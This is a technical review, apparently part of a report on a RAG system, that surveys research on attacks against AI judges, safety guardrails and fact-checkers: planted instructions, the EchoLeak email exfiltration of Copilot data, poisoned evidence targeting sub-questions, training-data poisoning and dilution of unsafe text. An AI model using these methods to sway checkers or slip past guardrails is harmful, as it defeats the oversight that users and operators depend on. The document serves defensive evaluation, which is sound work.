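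Maloyan's doctoral thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), repeats these results and describes them as a reduction of 47 to 55 percentage points. That range compares the committees with Gemma-3-4B, the single judge on which search worked best. Compared with Claude 3 Opus alone, at 42.9%, the reduction is 16 to 24 points. An operator who would otherwise use the best available judge should expect a gain closer to this lower range, and would have to pay for five or seven judges to get it.

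Simple voting can't easily explain even this gain. If the committee consisted of the study's five judges and their failures were unrelated, the plain command would sway at least three of them about 49% of the time, given its success rate against each judge. The reported rate for the committee is 18.7%. For automated search, the calculated rate is about 66% and the reported rate is 26.8%.

A text adapted to one judge may work less well on the others, which could explain the gap for the search attack. It can't explain the first gap, because every judge received the same kind of plain command. The committee results may instead count only changed verdicts, which were also less common than changed scores among single judges. If so, comparing 19.3% with 73.8% would exaggerate the benefit of a committee. Maloyan and Namiot don't specify which models made up each committee, and a committee of seven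 would need at least two models beyond the five they list.

Maloyan discusses the theory behind voting in terms of the Condorcet jury theorem. It holds that a majority becomes more likely to be right as voters join, provided that each is right more than half the time and their errors are independent. An attack can break the first condition. If a text sways each of three independent judges 73.8% of the time, it sways a majority of them with probability

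0.738³ + 3 × 0.738² × 0.262 ≈ 0.83.

A committee needs a majority of judges that usually resist the attack on their own, so a committee of weak judges would be worse than one weak judge. Maloyan accepts that Gemma-3-4B doesn't meet this condition and credits the committee's gain to the variety of its members.

### Whether written reasoning protects a judge

RAG2RAG's Judge writes an analysis. There is little direct evidence on whether this makes it harder to sway, and what exists isn't encouraging.

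In an earlier version of their paper, Li and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, with other judges. Attacks succeeded 75.20% of the time against DeepSeek-R1, 71.26% against GPT-4o and 69.00% against JudgeLM-13B, an open model trained specifically for judging. These success rates differ only slightly, but DeepSeek-R1's errors tended to be much larger than GPT-4o's. The average iSDR was 0.56 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.12 for GPT-4o, a gap of more than four points on the ten-point scale.

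This compares models that differ in much more than their reasoning. The prompt templates give a second hint. The plain template did better in both examples of large gaps, and it doesn't ask for an explanation, while the two longer templates do. But the longer templates also add judging criteria, and one tells the judge to write its own answer first. Neither comparison isolates the effect of a written analysis on the same judge facing the same attack.

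Reasoning could plausibly help an attacker, because a judge that continues from reasoning the attacker supplied can reach a verdict that follows logically from false premises. The second-strongest of the simple attacks in the same study used misleading context that imitated a judge's reasoning. Zhao and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Al Masoud and colleagues, found that almost empty answers could pass as correct up to 80% of the time if they looked like the beginning of a solution. The judges they tested included o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI.

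On the other hand, a judge that compares each passage with independent facts has a better chance of noticing a command that doesn't belong there, and the studies don't rule this out. Until someone runs the controlled comparison, an operator shouldn't count the Judge's written analysis as protection against planted instructions.

### Results for newer models

Most of these figures come from small open models or from proprietary models that companies have since replaced. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o from 2024. The current version of Li and colleagues' paper adds GPT-5 to its judges, but its main comparison of attacks still uses only four.

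*PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on a different task, answering questions about a passage that also contained a planted instruction, for example to promote a product or to claim that the service was unavailable. The instruction, which was not disguised, succeeded 92% of the time against GPT-4o, 83% against Gemini 3 Pro, 70% against GPT-5 and 31% against Claude Sonnet 4.5.

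These models were answering questions, not judging, so the percentages don't transfer directly. They do show that a newer, more capable model isn't necessarily safe from a plain instruction, and that models released within a few months of each other can differ greatly. All four date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may do better, but an operator would have to test them as judges to know.

Geng and colleagues also let an attacking model rewrite the instruction in response to the defence. They used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and averaged the results over 13 datasets. Against a defence that removes suspicious text before the model reads it, the undisguised instruction succeeded 11% of the time and the rewritten versions 86%. Against a detector called PromptGuard, the success rate rose from 30% to 92%. RAG2RAG's zero success rates for prompt injection came only from fixed attacks.

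Another experiment is more directly relevant to judges. The attacker wanted the model to give a false answer to the user's own question, and the planted text did not need to contain a command. The attack succeeded 81% of the time without a defence, and between 58% and 82% of the time with six of the eight defences. The only defence that brought the rate close to zero also made the system useless on unattacked questions.

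Text that targets a judge could also be hard to filter because it overlaps with the judge's task. For example, a review that claims the council has confirmed its contents addresses what the Judge has to decide without giving a command. A filter that looks for instructions unrelated to the task would find little to flag.

### What carries over to RAG2RAG

None of these studies tested RAG2RAG's Judge. With about seven billion parameters, it is probably closer in size to the more vulnerable judges than to the proprietary ones. Its special training might help, since JudgeLM-13B, which was also specially trained, had the lowest attack success rate in the comparison that included DeepSeek-R1. But that rate was still high, at 69%, and Liang and colleagues describe no training examples with instructions addressed to the Judge.

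Even results for a closely related model would be a poor guide, because an attack's success can vary widely by task. In tests by Li and colleagues, the strongest attack defeated Qwen2.5-7B in 60% of comparisons on translation but only 1% on mathematics. Deciding whether a passage about abortion is misleading is more like judging a summary than checking a sum, so the 1% figure is weak evidence that a judge would resist attacks on that task.

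Reading several passages at once might help a judge resist planted instructions. When Li and colleagues gave one judge more responses to choose from, it picked the attacked response less often, with the largest drop when the number of responses rose from two to three. But that judge had to choose a single winner, and only one response contained an attack. The result may not apply to RAG2RAG's Judge, which can accept every passage it reads, including several planted by an attacker.

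The effect of the structured output is harder to predict. A command to award a high score would have no obvious effect, because the Judge gives no score. But planted text might still affect the Judge's three output fields, by causing it to leave out the word "removed", apply that word to the council's page, or request a search that finds more planted text.

A direct test would give the Judge the same false review twice, once with an instruction addressed to the Judge and once without. Researchers could then count how often the instruction changed any of the three fields. They would need the version without it to separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of the false claim. They would also need to rewrite the instruction after each failure, as Geng and colleagues did.

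Attackers can also sway a judge by tampering with its training data. Al Masoud and colleagues describe an experiment in which an attacker who altered 1% of a judge's training data tripled the score of the attacker's own responses. In the same work, a tampered model for ranking retrieved documents put the planted document first 96.9% of the time. The Detective does similar ranking, so its training data needs protection too, even if the Judge learns to ignore every command in a passage.

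### Hidden instructions to AI reviewers

In July 2025, the news outlet Nikkei Asia reported that 17 research manuscripts on a public preprint server contained hidden instructions asking AI reviewers for favourable reviews. Human readers would not normally have noticed these instructions. The lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries.

One author said that the instruction was inappropriate and that the manuscript would be withdrawn from a conference. Another defended the practice as a check on reviewers who used AI against the rules.

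The International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the largest in the field, responded in a statement that hiding an instruction to obtain a favourable review is scientific misconduct. It added that its ban on AI-written reviews didn't excuse the attempt. It made an exception for hidden text meant only to detect whether a reviewer had used AI.

Nikkei Asia's report shows that people outside security research had a motive to plant instructions and needed no special access, because an author submits a manuscript for assessment just as the gym owner submits a review. The report didn't establish that any of the instructions had changed a decision.

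### EchoLeak and the filter in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using an organisation's emails, files and chats, making it a RAG system whose knowledge base includes messages from strangers. In June 2025, security researchers at Aim Labs disclosed a flaw in Copilot that they called EchoLeak. An attacker could send an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. If the employee later asked a question that caused Copilot to retrieve the email, Copilot could follow the instructions and send private information outside the organisation, without the employee clicking on anything.

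Microsoft had a filter to detect injected instructions, but it failed to stop the researchers' email. Like RAG2RAG's checker, the filter read text from an attacker and decided whether another model could safely use it. But it may not have been a language model that writes out its reasons, so EchoLeak doesn't test a design like RAG2RAG's. The failure was serious because Copilot could read private files and send their contents out.

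Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The company said it knew of no affected customers. The known case is therefore a demonstration by researchers, with no confirmed data theft.

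## Safety classifiers that change their verdict when harmless documents are added

Retrieved text can change a checker's verdict even when the text is accurate and nobody planted it. *RAG Makes Guardrails Unsafe?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested safety classifiers on the same questions with and without Wikipedia passages. Adding the passages changed the classifiers' labels in about one case in ten.

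### Five guardrails and 6,795 harmful questions

A guardrail can check the question before the generator answers it, or the answer before the user sees it. If it receives the RAG system's whole prompt, it also reads the retrieved passages.

She et al. tested five models. Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4 are versions of Meta's Llama models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, fine-tuned to label text safe or unsafe. GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B are general reasoning models from OpenAI. They weren't built as guardrails, so the researchers gave them Llama Guard's instructions. The researchers also set their reasoning effort to low.

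The 6,795 harmful questions came from seven public benchmarks, two of which supplied about three-quarters of the questions. For each question, a retriever picked five of nearly 28 million passages from English Wikipedia, and the software placed them before the question. Eight language models then produced 54,179 answers to these longer prompts.

In the answer checks, each guardrail classified the same answer twice, once with only the question and once with the question and its passages. Only the passages differed, and the guardrails ran at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output. The passages were therefore the likely cause of any change in the label.

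Suppose a resident asks the town's assistant how to get into a neighbour's locked car, and the guardrail labels the question unsafe. Adding five encyclopaedia passages about car locks doesn't make the request any less harmful, so the label should stay the same. One group of researchers calls a guardrail robust if adding harmless documents never changes its label.

### Flip rate, and flips in each direction

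Let g(x) be the guardrail's label for a question x, and let x_RAG be the same question with its passages. The flip rate is

FR = |{x : g(x) ≠ g(x_RAG)}| / |dataset|,

which is the number of questions whose label changes, divided by the number of questions. For answers, the comparison is between g(x, y) and g(x_RAG, y), where y is the answer.

Researchers can calculate a flip rate without knowing the correct labels, which makes it easy to measure on a large scale. But it counts a corrected mistake the same way as a new one, so She and colleagues also separate negative flips, where a right label becomes wrong, from positive flips, where a wrong label becomes right.

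Suppose a guardrail labels 900 of 1,000 harmful questions unsafe and misses the other 100. When passages are added, it changes 80 of the 900 to safe and 30 of the 100 to unsafe. The flip rate is 11% (110 flips), and 80 of those flips, or 73%, are negative. The guardrail now misses 100 + 80 − 30 = 150 questions, so its miss rate has risen from 10% to 15%. With 55 flips in each direction, the flip rate would be the same but the miss rate would have stayed at 10%.

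### How often the labels changed

In the question checks, the flip rate averaged 10.9% and ranged from 3% to 24%. Llama Guard 4, the newest of the three Llama Guards, had the highest rate, and the two GPT-oss models had the lowest. Every question was harmful, so any change from unsafe to safe was an error. On average, 72% of the flips were errors of this kind.

The actual damage may be somewhat worse than the 72% suggests. She and colleagues also found that the share of harmful questions missed rose by an average of 7.3 percentage points. If 72% of each guardrail's flips had been negative, the rise would have been only

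10.9 × (0.72 − 0.28) ≈ 4.8 points.

The figures are compatible if 72% is an average across guardrails and the guardrails that flipped most also had the largest share of negative flips. In that case, about 84% of all flips were new errors.

In the answer checks, the flip rate averaged 8.4% and ranged from 5% to 15%, and the models ranked differently than they had in the question checks. GPT-oss-20B was the second most stable model on questions but the least stable on answers. The order of the Llama Guard versions, from most to least stable, reversed from 3, 2, 4 on questions to 4, 2, 3 on answers. An operator who tested a guardrail on only one task would learn little about its stability on the other.

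The answers had no correct labels to compare with, so She and colleagues labelled 150 of the flips by hand, 30 for each guardrail. They later added 50 flips on answers to harmless questions, 10 for each guardrail.

| Guardrail | Negative flips, answers to harmful questions | Negative flips, answers to harmless questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 57% | 90% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 33% | 80% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 80% | 70% |
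| GPT-oss-20B | 73% | 40% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 77% | 30% |
| All five | 64% | 62% |

With 150 flips, the 95% confidence interval for the 64% is about 56% to 72%, so the passages very probably did more harm than good overall. The figures for individual guardrails are much less precise. The passages may have helped Llama Guard 3, since on harmful questions they corrected twice as many of its labels as they made wrong.

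### One passage is enough

She et al. varied the number of passages from one to ten. A single passage caused most of the flips. In the answer checks, GPT-oss-20B's flip rate was 12.4% with one passage and 15.5% with eight, and the other models' rates rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points as passages were added. Retrieving fewer documents would therefore not help much.

Choosing different documents didn't solve the problem either. When the passages were picked at random from Wikipedia, flip rates on answers fell by 1.4 to 2.6 points for four of the five models. On questions, they made three models more stable and two less stable. The main experiments used BM25, a retriever that ranks passages by the words they share with the question. Replacing it with Contriever, which compares vectors as the retriever in the swimming pool example does, lowered most of the flip rates, but many flips remained.

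A further test used 1,569 harmless questions from two benchmarks that check for needless refusals. The guardrails changed their labels on about 14% of these questions, but on average only 33% of the flips were negative. Most of the others were false alarms that became correct labels when the passages were added.

Adding harmless passages tended to shift the guardrails' verdicts towards "safe", whether or not the question was harmful. She and colleagues suggest that guardrails may associate encyclopaedic prose with safe content, or may default to "safe" when more complicated input makes them uncertain. Their experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

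In part, the guardrail behaves as if it had become more lenient, which an operator might offset by making it stricter. But a third of the verdict changes on harmless questions were from safe to unsafe, and a stricter setting would not undo those.

### More reasoning and a better prompt

She and colleagues tried two general remedies and describe the improvements as minor. The first was to set the GPT-oss models to high reasoning effort, so that they wrote a longer analysis before giving a label. This lowered GPT-oss-120B's flip rate by about 0.5 points on questions and 1.5 points on answers. Negative flips also made up a smaller share of the remaining flips on questions, but were still the majority.

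The gain on questions looks small partly because GPT-oss-120B started with the lowest flip rate, about 3%, so a fall of half a point removes roughly a sixth of its flips. We can't tell from this experiment whether reasoning would help a less stable model more, because the researchers left out the results for GPT-oss-20B, which ran out of tokens before reaching a verdict in about 20% of cases.

*Reasoning's Razor* (2025) reports that reasoning improves a safety detector's accuracy but can lower its recall, the share of harmful content it catches, at critical settings. These findings don't cover text written to mislead the checker, where the evidence that reasoning helps is also weak.

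The second remedy was a new prompt, which warned the guardrail that the user's message might contain retrieved documents and told it to ignore them. This lowered the flip rate on questions for three of the five models and on answers for all five. But for four of the five, a larger share of the flips on questions were negative, which means the prompt was better at preventing useful changes than harmful ones. The total number of errors could still have fallen. For example, 80 flips of which 80% are negative contain 64 errors, fewer than the 70 in 100 flips of which 70% are negative.

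If a guardrail only has to decide whether a question is harmful, a simpler remedy is for the software to send it the question alone, before adding any passages. She et al. used this arrangement as their baseline.

### Harmless text can dilute harmful text

*LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 15 guardrails for a related failure by surrounding short texts with known labels with harmless Wikipedia text. As the total length grew from 256 to 32,768 words, the average share of unsafe texts that the guardrails caught fell from 76% to 25%. Their ability to recognise safe texts hardly changed.

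Large drops in detection began at lengths that are ordinary for RAG. Five passages like those in the study by She and colleagues total at least about 800 words. Llama Guard 3 caught 66% of the unsafe texts at 256 words but only 38% at about 1,000 words. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B fell only from 84% to 82%, so not every classifier has this weakness.

To find the cause, Chen and colleagues repeated the unsafe text until it filled the whole input. The detection rate then fell only from 85% to 68%. Most of the original loss therefore came from dilution: the unsafe text was a smaller part of what the guardrail read. In the six guardrails whose internals they examined, attention to the unsafe text (its weight in producing the label) fell by a factor of three to five.

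Unsafe text was also easier to miss in the middle of the input than at either end. If a judge reads several passages in a row, their order could affect which unsafe ones it catches.

The two studies differ on whether relevant documents are worse than random ones. Chen and colleagues found that guardrails caught slightly more unsafe text when the surrounding material was on the same topic, whereas She and colleagues found that relevant passages flipped more verdicts in answer checks. These results don't directly contradict each other, because a flip can correct a wrong verdict, and She and colleagues added the passages to the question, not to the answer being checked.

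Chen and colleagues' main remedy was to split a long input into chunks, check each one separately and label the whole input unsafe if any chunk was flagged. With the chunk size adjusted to the input's length, this raised the six guardrails' average F1 score from 0.65 to 0.82. F1 falls if a detector misses unsafe text or raises false alarms.

The drawback is that every extra chunk is another chance of a false alarm. If a guardrail wrongly flags a share p of harmless chunks, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in N chunks is

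1 − (1 − p)^N.

If p is 1%, that is about 5% for five chunks and 72% for 128. The main test probably understates this problem, because Chen and colleagues had already removed any Wikipedia text that a group of guardrails flagged. The method still improved F1 by 12 to 24 points when they used chats, code or Chinese text as the harmless material.

A judge that checks each passage alone would also miss conflicts between passages. The gym owner's false review of the swimming pool looks harmless by itself, and a judge can detect that it conflicts with the council's page only by reading both.

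### Checkers built to read retrieved text

General guardrails learn mostly from short questions and answers, so a model trained on retrieved passages might be more stable. Rai (2026), in *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, cites the flip rates found by She and colleagues as a reason to build such a model. Rai's detector has about half a billion parameters. It reads the question and the passages together, writes a short reason and labels the pair safe, suspicious or malicious.

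A larger model wrote 5,233 training and test examples, and a second model from a different family labelled them again without seeing the first labels. The two sets of labels matched on 95% of the examples. On held-out examples of the same kind, the trained detector caught 99.4% of the malicious ones and wrongly flagged 2.6% of the harmless ones. Before training, the same model caught only 11.6% of the malicious ones.

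Rai also tested whether the detector used context. Each of 120 pairs put the same sentence in two settings, such as an instruction to delete files that is normal in a software manual and malicious in a news article. The detector labelled both versions correctly in 75% of pairs, compared with 27% for a small version of Llama Guard 3 and 17.5% for a keyword filter.

But the detector caught almost none of the planted texts from *PoisonedRAG*, even though 500 of its examples were labelled as poisoning. Those texts contain no instructions, and Rai designed the detector to find instructions that don't fit the question. The good results come from artificial examples made by the same process as the training data, and Rai doesn't claim that the detector resists adaptive attacks.

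*Granite Guardian* (2024) presents a family of models that can check whether retrieved passages are relevant, whether an answer is grounded in them, and whether a text is harmful. The passages have to affect such a model's verdict on grounding, but they should not affect its verdict on whether a request is dangerous. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) notes that fine-tuned checkers of this type need new data and retraining whenever the policy or subject changes.

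Retrieval can even improve a safety verdict if the classifier was built for it. In *Class-RAG*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024) gave a content moderation model at Meta a reference library that its operators could update without retraining the model. They report better classification and more resistance to attack than with fine-tuning alone, and found that performance improved as the library grew. Because the library's contents were chosen to help the classifier, they are closer to RAG2RAG's value source than to passages from an open knowledge base.

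A different architecture may also help. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) introduces LLaDA-Guard, which compares how well a whole text fits its models of safe and unsafe content. Its accuracy stayed close to its peak as harmless filler was added, while several ordinary guardrails did much worse when the decisive words came early in a long text.

### A judge that cannot ignore the documents

RAG2RAG's Judge can't use the simplest remedy, because its job is to assess retrieved passages. Flip rate also needs some adjustment before it can measure the Judge's stability. For a general guardrail, any change in verdict caused by the passages is suspect, but a Judge whose verdict stayed the same after it received the council's timetable would be failing to use evidence it needs.

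A fairer test would keep the relevant evidence fixed and add an irrelevant passage. Researchers could give the Judge the council's page and the gym owner's review, then add an encyclopaedia passage about the history of swimming pools. A flip would be harmful if the Judge stopped marking the review as removed or began marking the council's page as removed. Researchers could repeat the test with the passages in different orders.

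The 10.9% and 8.4% figures can't serve as estimates for the Judge. They come from general guardrails that apply fixed safety categories to a question or an answer, whereas Liang and colleagues trained the Judge on questions paired with passages. Rai's results suggest that such training could make a large difference, at least on familiar kinds of examples. The main study also used only Wikipedia passages, and reviews or council notices might affect a guardrail differently.

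Harmless documents may also make the generator less safe. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), a test of five open models, Qwen-2.5-7B gave more harmful responses when it received documents that were on the topic of the question but didn't contain the answer. If such documents also made a judge more lenient, the generator and the judge could both fail on the same question without any attack.

The Judge also has to apply the laws and ethical guidance in the value source. *SafePyramid* (2026) tested ten leading language models and five guardrails on applying safety rules supplied in their input, and found them "far from reliable". They had particular trouble when one rule depended on another or when the policy defined new concepts, both of which are common in law. Checking one rule at a time improved the results. A judge model could do this more easily with statutes than with passages that contradict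 each other.

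## Fact-checking agents misled by planted evidence

A judge model can ignore every planted instruction and still reach a false verdict by reasoning correctly from evidence that an attacker made up. He, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *FACT2FICTION* on two automated fact-checkers, DEFAME and InFact. Their attack, Fact2Fiction, plants short false passages that look like ordinary evidence. With about eight passages per claim, it reversed 42% of DEFAME's correct verdicts and 46% of InFact's.

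### How DEFAME and InFact check a claim

*DEFAME* (Braun, Rothermel and colleagues, 2024) describes a system modelled on the routine of human fact-checkers. A language model reads the claim and plans searches for the information it lacks. Software runs the searches, and the model summarises the useful results in a report. The model then discusses the claim step by step and chooses a verdict, such as "supported" or "refuted". If it finds too little information, it plans new searches, for up to three rounds in total. Finally, it writes a short justification with links to the main evidence.

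InFact divides the claim more explicitly, into a set of sub-questions. It then searches for evidence on each one, answers them in turn and combines the answers into a verdict. Braun and colleagues adapted it from DEFAME for a 2024 contest on AVeriTeC, a benchmark of real claims that professional fact-checkers had already assessed.

InFact's team won the AVeriTeC contest against 20 other entries, with a score of 63%. The score requires both a correct verdict and good enough evidence (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*). Because InFact and DEFAME are so closely related, an attack that works on both may not work on an unrelated fact-checker.

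RAG2RAG's Detective and Judge work in a loop similar to DEFAME's, but with no stated limit on the number of rounds. DEFAME shows its verdict and reasons directly to the user, while the Judge's output goes to the generator only as advice.

DEFAME has no equivalent of RAG2RAG's value source. It relies on source variety and the search engine's own checks to avoid unreliable sources. Braun and colleagues list this as a limitation and write that their results don't yet justify real-world use.

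### Why evidence about the whole claim often misses

He and colleagues give the example of a claim that Sean Connery wrote a letter refusing to appear in an Apple commercial. To get a fact-checker to accept this claim, an attacker could plant a passage in which Connery's friends confirm that he wrote the letter. A basic RAG system searches with the claim itself, so it would probably find the passage and might treat it as true.

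A checker that splits the claim into sub-questions also checks what kind of source first published the letter. The friends' supposed testimony doesn't answer that question, so the retriever is less likely to select it. Genuine passages trace the letter to Scoopertino, a website that publishes satirical news about Apple. Even if the testimony misleads the checker on another sub-question, this finding should be enough to show that the letter is satire.

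Planted evidence is more effective when it matches the checker's sub-questions. It resembles the checker's searches, so the retriever is more likely to select it. It also answers each sub-question, which leaves fewer genuine findings to contradict the false ones. The checker may then reach a wrong verdict even if it combines its answers logically.

A simplified model shows how much this could help an attacker. Suppose that one true answer always saves the verdict, so the attack has to corrupt the answers to all n sub-questions. If it corrupts each with probability p, independently of the others, it succeeds with probability

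P(success) = pⁿ.

With four sub-questions, the result is about 6% when p is 0.5 and about 66% when p is 0.9. Real checkers are less strict. PoisonedRAG's texts address the whole claim, yet they still reversed at least a third of each system's verdicts.

The published figures also suggest that division protects the two systems in different ways. At the smallest budget, PoisonedRAG's broad texts made up 69% of the evidence retrieved by a basic RAG system, 66% of DEFAME's and only 25% of InFact's. InFact's sub-questions therefore kept most of these texts out. DEFAME retrieved them in nearly the same proportion as the basic system but was misled less often.

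### Budgets and success rates

He and colleagues used 500 claims from AVeriTeC, each with its own knowledge base averaging about 823 passages. For each system, they kept only the claims it had correctly supported or refuted before the attack, which left 269 for DEFAME and 274 for InFact. An attack succeeded if it reversed the verdict.

The attacker couldn't see the system's internal workings but could submit the claim beforehand and read the verdict and justification. Each planted passage had at most 30 words, and there were 1%, 2%, 4% or 8% as many planted passages as clean ones. Both the attacks and the fact-checkers used GPT-4o-mini.

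| Budget (planted passages per claim) | DEFAME, planted instruction | DEFAME, PoisonedRAG | DEFAME, Fact2Fiction | InFact, planted instruction | InFact, PoisonedRAG | InFact, Fact2Fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (about 8) | 19.3% | 33.5% | 42.4% | 16.1% | 35.8% | 46.0% |
| 2% (about 16) | 21.6% | 40.9% | 52.0% | 16.1% | 43.1% | 54.5% |
| 4% (about 33) | 22.3% | 45.0% | 58.4% | 12.8% | 42.3% | 56.6% |
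| 8% (about 66) | 21.2% | 42.4% | 63.6% | 13.9% | 45.3% | 59.9% |

The Fact2Fiction paper describes its attack's success rates as "8.9%–21.2% higher" than PoisonedRAG's. These figures are percentage-point differences, both for DEFAME (42.4 − 33.5 = 8.9 and 63.6 − 42.4 = 21.2). The relative increases across the two systems, DEFAME and InFact, range from about 26% to 50%. The text also gives the gain on InFact at the smallest budget as 9.2 points, but the figures in the results table give 10.2 (46.0 − 35.8).

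Fact2Fiction's advantage at the smallest budget was only one point against the basic RAG system, which doesn't divide claims. This supports the explanation that the attack's strength comes from matching sub-questions. At the largest budget, PoisonedRAG did 12 to 15 points worse on DEFAME and InFact than on the basic system, while Fact2Fiction did only 2 to 6 points worse. Dividing claims therefore gave little protection against an attack that also divides them.

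The attacks' success rates depend heavily on the fact-checker's language model. When DEFAME ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash or DeepSeek-V3, Fact2Fiction succeeded about 25% of the time at the smallest budget, only three or four percentage points above PoisonedRAG. At the largest budget, Fact2Fiction succeeded about 46% of the time. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be harder to mislead.

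Some reversals may also be due to chance, since a language model can give a different verdict when it checks the same claim again. The main results don't include a repeat run without an attack, which would show how often this happens. But the crudest attack, which planted only the claim itself or a statement that it was false, reversed 15% to 20% of verdicts, so chance is unlikely to explain more than that.

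He and colleagues placed their passages directly in the knowledge base, where the retriever ranked them by similarity of meaning. On the open web, an attacker's pages would first have to rank highly in a search engine, which is one of the two protections DEFAME relies on. The test is closer to the case of the town's assistant, whose knowledge base accepts reviews directly from the public.

### False evidence where instructions fail

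The planted instructions told the checker which verdict to give. They reversed 13% to 22% of verdicts, about as many as the crudest attack. They made up 43% to 46% of the evidence DEFAME retrieved, so the model often received the instructions without following them. An operator who tested DEFAME only with these instructions would have thought it much safer than it was. However, the instructions were plain and fixed, and disguised or adaptive ones might have worked better.

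RAG2RAG also handled injected commands better than PoisonedRAG's false statements. Resistance to commands and resistance to false evidence therefore need separate tests. In *GPE*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a fact-checking benchmark that measures each. One of its four attacks plants an instruction, while the other three use false evidence, including genuine documents with altered names, dates or quantities. Developers have generally used only benign documents to test fact-checkers that retrieve evidence, so the benchmark keeps each claim fixed and varies the share of planted evidence.

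He et al. scored DEFAME's verdicts but not its reasoning, so ordinary reasoning errors may have contributed to some reversals. But at the largest budget, planted passages made up 95% of the evidence DEFAME retrieved. A careful person relying only on that evidence would probably have reached the same false conclusions. DEFAME still gave the right verdict on about a quarter of the claims, perhaps because its model had learned the facts in training.

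Better reasoning might have helped InFact more at the smallest budget, where only 25% of its retrieved evidence was planted but 46% of its verdicts were reversed. A few false passages can be enough to reverse a verdict if they address the points on which it depends. *ADMIT* (2025) reports that its attack had an average success rate of 86% against RAG-based fact-checking across 11 language models, and that it still worked when the system also had strong evidence against the false verdict.

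### What a justification tells an attacker

Braun and colleagues argue that explanations keep an automated fact-checker from becoming a "black-box authority" and that users should be able to challenge its decisions. In 185 ratings of reports on 36 claims, people found that DEFAME's reports justified their verdicts better than those from GPT-4o, which reasoned step by step without searching for evidence.

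A fact-checker's explanation of its verdict can also help an attacker. In one example from He and colleagues, a fact-checker rejects the claim that New Zealand's new Food Bill bans gardening, explaining that the bill affirms people's right to grow food for their own use. This explanation shows readers why the claim is false, but it also shows an attacker which point the verdict depends on. The attacker can infer that a less relevant matter, such as the public's reaction to the bill, had little influence.

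He and colleagues measured the value of this information by removing one use of it at a time. When the attacker no longer used the justification to decide which sub-questions got the most planted evidence, the success rate against InFact at the smallest budget fell from 46.0% to 33.6%. Their claim that justifications can raise the success rate by up to 12.4 points comes from this difference. With more passages to plant, the attacker could cover every sub-question anyway, and the benefit at the 4% budget was only 0.8 points.

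Using the justification to choose which claims to put in the passages added another 1.5 to 6.6 points, depending on the system and budget. Neither experiment removed both uses of the justification at once, so its total benefit to the attacker is unknown.

Hiding all justifications would give too little protection to make up for what users would lose, which is the links that might lead them to a suspicious source. The attack still reversed at least a third of verdicts when either of its uses of justifications was removed, and an attacker can often guess the sub-questions from the claim. Even so, a justification doesn't prove that a verdict is right, since the attack in *ADMIT* also made fact-checkers write deceptive justifications.

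RAG2RAG avoids some of this trade-off because the public doesn't see the Judge's verdict. The council's staff would have to keep any log of passages marked as removed private, because the gym owner could learn from it which reviews had failed and why.

### Defences against the planted evidence

He and colleagues tested two defences by rerunning the attacks at the smallest budget. The first reworded the claim before the system checked it, so the planted passages would match it less closely. Fact2Fiction's success rate fell from 42.4% to 39.4% on DEFAME and from 46.0% to 39.4% on InFact.

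The other defence, clustering as in TrustRAG's first stage, lowered Fact2Fiction's success rate to 26.0% on DEFAME and 26.6% on InFact. PoisonedRAG's rate fell further, to 10.0% and 13.9%. He and colleagues suggest that Fact2Fiction's passages are harder to group because they address different sub-questions.

The paper's conclusion that current defences are ineffective seems too strong for clustering, which prevented about four in ten reversals. Even with clustering, though, both systems gave an incorrect or inconclusive verdict on about 47% of the claims they had previously got right. An inconclusive verdict of "not enough evidence" might satisfy an attacker who only wants to create doubt.

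He and colleagues compared the perplexity scores of clean and planted passages and found that they overlapped substantially, so a filter that removed most of the planted passages would also remove many clean ones. The survey *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026) also describes existing defences as insufficient against manipulated evidence.

### The Evaluation Agent and its Trust Index

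Giri, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy RAG*, propose a detector called the Evaluation Agent, which screens the retrieved documents and then compares them with the generated answer. It combines its findings into a score between 0 and 1, the Trust Index:

T = 0.4F + 0.35C + 0.25(1 − P).

F measures how strongly the documents support the answer, C measures how well the documents agree, and P is the estimated probability of poisoning. To calculate P, the agent looks for five warning signs: typical command phrases, odd formatting, contradictions within a document, contradictions between documents, and a document whose meaning is far from that of the others. It distrusts the result if T is below 0.5.

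A high P can lower this sum by only 0.25, so an answer with strong support could pass despite obvious poisoning. When P is above 0.70, the agent therefore multiplies T by

d(P) = 1 − 0.4 × (P − 0.70) / 0.30.

For example, if T is 0.59 and P is 0.9, then d is about 0.73 and the final score is 0.43, low enough to raise an alarm.

Giri and colleagues tested the agent on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Each run had 100 cases, about 15 of them poisoned. Against a mixture of attacks, the agent was 91% accurate, while a system that accepted everything would have been 85% accurate. The agent raised no false alarms but caught only 40% of the poisoned cases. The detection rate varied greatly with the type of change.

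| Change made to the document | Poisoned cases caught |
|---|---|
| An added instruction | 100% |
| An added contradiction | 53% |
| Misleading qualifiers | 20% |
| Swapped names or numbers | 0% |

These percentages are imprecise because there were so few poisoned cases. The 95% confidence interval for the 40% is about 20% to 64%. The true detection rates may also be somewhat higher, because Giri and colleagues counted a miss even when the retriever had not selected the altered document.

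Results were worse on FEVER, a dataset of claims for fact-checking. The agent was 73% accurate, 12 points below a system that trusted everything. The average scores of clean and poisoned cases differed by only 0.035, compared with 0.225 on TruthfulQA, so the usual threshold could not separate them well. Giri and colleagues conclude that the agent needs separate calibration for each subject area.

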